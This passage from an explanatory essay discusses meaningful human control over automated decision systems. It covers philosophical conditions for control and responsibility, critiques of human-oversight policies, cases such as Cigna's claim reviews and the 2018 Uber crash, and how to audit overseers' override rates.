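*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), by Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, gives an influential account of such control, mainly for weapons and self-driving cars. It builds on John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, in which a person controls an action if it comes from a decision process that is her own and responds to reasons. The paper extends this idea to systems made up of people and machines, and sets two conditions for meaningful human control.

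Tracking requires the system's behaviour to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people and to the facts that bear on those reasons. Tracing requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand what it can do and how it may affect the world, and to understand that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects.

Neither condition requires a person to approve each decision, so a well-designed system could meet both while running unattended. A system with an edit button could still fail both. A radiologist who sees that a spur is an artefact has good reason to expect a lower grade. If a side channel keeps the grade unchanged, the model fails to track her reason. A leaky model can also fail by changing the grade when she merely confirms a spur that is really there. Tracing fails if the developer knows about the leak but not how the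 hospital uses the model, while the radiologist knows the hospital's procedures but has never heard of leakage.

Sterz and colleagues set out four conditions that concern the overseer herself. She has causal power if she can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects, and epistemic access if she knows enough about her situation to choose well. She has self-control if she can decide on any available action and carry it out, which a very dull job may prevent by making her mind wander. She has fitting intentions if she wants to reduce the risks she is there to reduce. On their account, she is morally responsible if she meets the first three conditions and effective if she meets all four.

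The table applies both accounts to a concept editor.

| Condition | What the software can supply | What depends on staffing and authority |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking | Decisions that respond to true corrections and stay put when nothing relevant has changed | Policies that let staff act on good reasons |
| Tracing | Test results showing what edits do | A person who understands them and accepts responsibility |
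| Causal power | Working edits and a direct override | Permission to use them, and time before the decision takes effect |
| Epistemic access | The concepts, the original input and a preview of each edit's effect | Expertise, training and enough time per case |
| Self-control | Some help with attention, such as planted errors | Manageable workloads, breaks and rotation |
| Fitting intentions | Very little | Incentives, and freedom to disagree with the system |

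The software can supply much of the first four, but the last two depend almost entirely on the employer. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) suggests that a satisfying job may encourage the right intentions, but acknowledges that designers may be unable to stop people with conflicting interests from overseeing badly.

The EDPS describes two cases that show how an employer can undermine the control that software gives its users. From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three groups that received different levels of help. Advisers could override it, but they had too much work and little guidance, and some local managers discouraged or banned overrides. In the other case, an experiment with 1,400 hiring and lending professionals, participants were no more likely to follow recommendations from a fair system than from an unfair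 one, and they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness.

### Can a human check make a bad system acceptable?

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveyed 41 policy documents: 23 passed or proposed laws, eight pieces of official guidance, and ten documents on two controversial kinds of risk-assessment tool in the United States, one used in criminal justice and the other in child welfare. The least demanding policies restrict decisions made by software alone. Others require that staff keep their discretion, and the strictest call for "meaningful" human input.

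Green argues that human oversight policies have two flaws. First, most research suggests that people can't reliably do what the policies expect. Second, the policies therefore make faulty algorithms look acceptable, because an agency can respond to any criticism of its algorithm by pointing to the person who makes the final decision. The agency and its supplier can then leave that person to answer for the errors.

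In 2023, ProPublica reported on software used by the private health insurer Cigna. The software compared patients' diagnoses with the tests and treatments Cigna considered appropriate for them, and passed mismatches to company doctors for rejection. Over two months in 2022, the doctors rejected more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor told ProPublica that doctors signed off on claims in batches without opening the patients' files.

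Cigna disputed this account. It said the software only checks billing codes for common, low-cost procedures and helps pay doctors faster. It also said the check happens after treatment and so doesn't deny anyone care, although a patient may still have to pay the bill. Patients sued in California in July 2023. In March 2025, a federal judge dismissed part of the case and let the rest continue. The judge was deciding whether the patients had stated a valid legal claim, not whether their allegations were true.

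Sterz and colleagues accept much of the evidence against human oversight but warn against abandoning oversight altogether. They cite a 2020 study by Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues as evidence that some people do catch algorithms' errors. In that study, child-welfare call screeners were less likely to follow a risk score when a technical fault had made it wrong. The screeners also had information about the families that didn't come from the score. Failures in other workplaces show only that particular arrangements don't work. Abolishing the human check would not repair the algorithm, and it would leave people such as Uber's suspended drivers with nobody to review their cases.

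This reply defends tested oversight, and Green would accept much of it. He proposes that before using an algorithm, an agency justify its use in writing, with evidence that any planned human oversight works, and then obtain public approval. He doesn't want governments to ban algorithms or rely on them alone. His objection therefore remains strong against any policy that treats the mere presence of a person as a safeguard, but it is much weaker where an organisation can show how many errors its overseers catch.

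### Blame without control

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish introduced the term "moral crumple zone" for cases in which a person with little control over an automated system takes the blame for an accident. This protects the system and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash. Elish's examples include the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, in which the autopilot disconnected and the pilots suddenly had to fly the plane themselves.

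In 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its safety driver was watching a television show on her phone. The EDPS notes that investigators criticised both the driver's distraction and Uber's failure to ensure that she was paying attention. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, which settled with the victim's family. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She bore some blame, since an attentive driver might have braked in time, but Uber had given her a long, uneventful monitoring task, and people are known to lose attention during such tasks.

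A concept editor could make such blame more likely by providing better evidence against the radiologist without giving her more control. If a false "bone spur present" finding leads to patient harm, the hospital's records will show that the finding was on her screen, that she could have removed it, and that she approved the case. They may not show that she had 40 more cases waiting, or that removing it would not have changed the grade.

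On Sterz and colleagues' account, she would be responsible only if she had causal power, sufficient knowledge and self-control, although they caution that legal responsibility can follow different rules. If she and the hospital both met these conditions, they would share responsibility. People's sense of responsibility seems to depend on similar things. In *Don't blame me* (2026), overseers who had no meaningful choice before a drone crash felt less knowledgeable, and less causally connected to the crash, than those who had a meaningful choice.

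The EDPS recommends investigating the whole system after a failure, including the number of alerts and the procedures for handling them, instead of asking only why the operator didn't stop it. For the radiologist, this would mean rerunning the model with the spur removed and checking how long her queue was.

### Records that reveal real control

An organisation can do much of this checking before anything goes wrong. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) suggests measuring how many errors operators detect, how often they override the system and how quickly they react. It also suggests logging every override, regularly planting errors, and auditing a sample of decisions, for example 10%. The checklist is a voluntary aid for EU institutions and sets no pass marks, so an institution would not fail it even if an overseer scored badly on every measure.

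Review time is the easiest of these to record. An average of 1.2 seconds is strong evidence that nobody read the files. Even an average of 60 seconds doesn't prove that overseers read them, because a case can sit open while the overseer does something else.

Override rates are even harder to interpret. The EDPS reports that Spanish police followed VioGén, a system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, in 95% of cases. That could reflect blind trust or a system that is usually right. Two overseers with the same override rate can also have opposite effects. Suppose each handles 1,000 yes/no decisions, 50 of them wrong, and changes 40. An overseer who changes only wrong decisions reduces the errors to 10, while one who changes only correct decisions increases them to 90.

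| | First overseer | Second overseer |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions fixed | 30 | 5 |
| Correct decisions spoiled | 10 | 35 |
| Wrong decisions afterwards | 30 | 80 |

To tell the two overseers apart, an auditor needs the right answer for each changed decision, ideally from a second expert who doesn't know what the model or the overseer decided. The auditor must also check decisions that the overseers left alone, because the missed errors are there. A 10% sample of these would contain about two errors for the first overseer and four or five for the second, too few for a reliable comparison. Planting 100 known errors would give a much clearer result, if they are as hard to spot as real ones.

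An editable layer makes part of the audit easier. If the software saves the concept values and the decision from before and after each edit, the auditor can see which edits changed the outcome. Counting edits alone would have overstated the clinicians' influence in the dermatology study, since most of their edits left the model's diagnosis unchanged. The log should also show when the overseer opened the case, when she finished, and when the decision took effect.

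Organisations should be careful about turning these measures into targets. Robodebt, an Australian scheme, sent welfare recipients automated debt notices that were often wrong. The EDPS attributes some of the harm to targets that rewarded staff for the number of notices they issued rather than for accuracy. A target for overrides could do similar damage by encouraging overseers to change decisions that were right.
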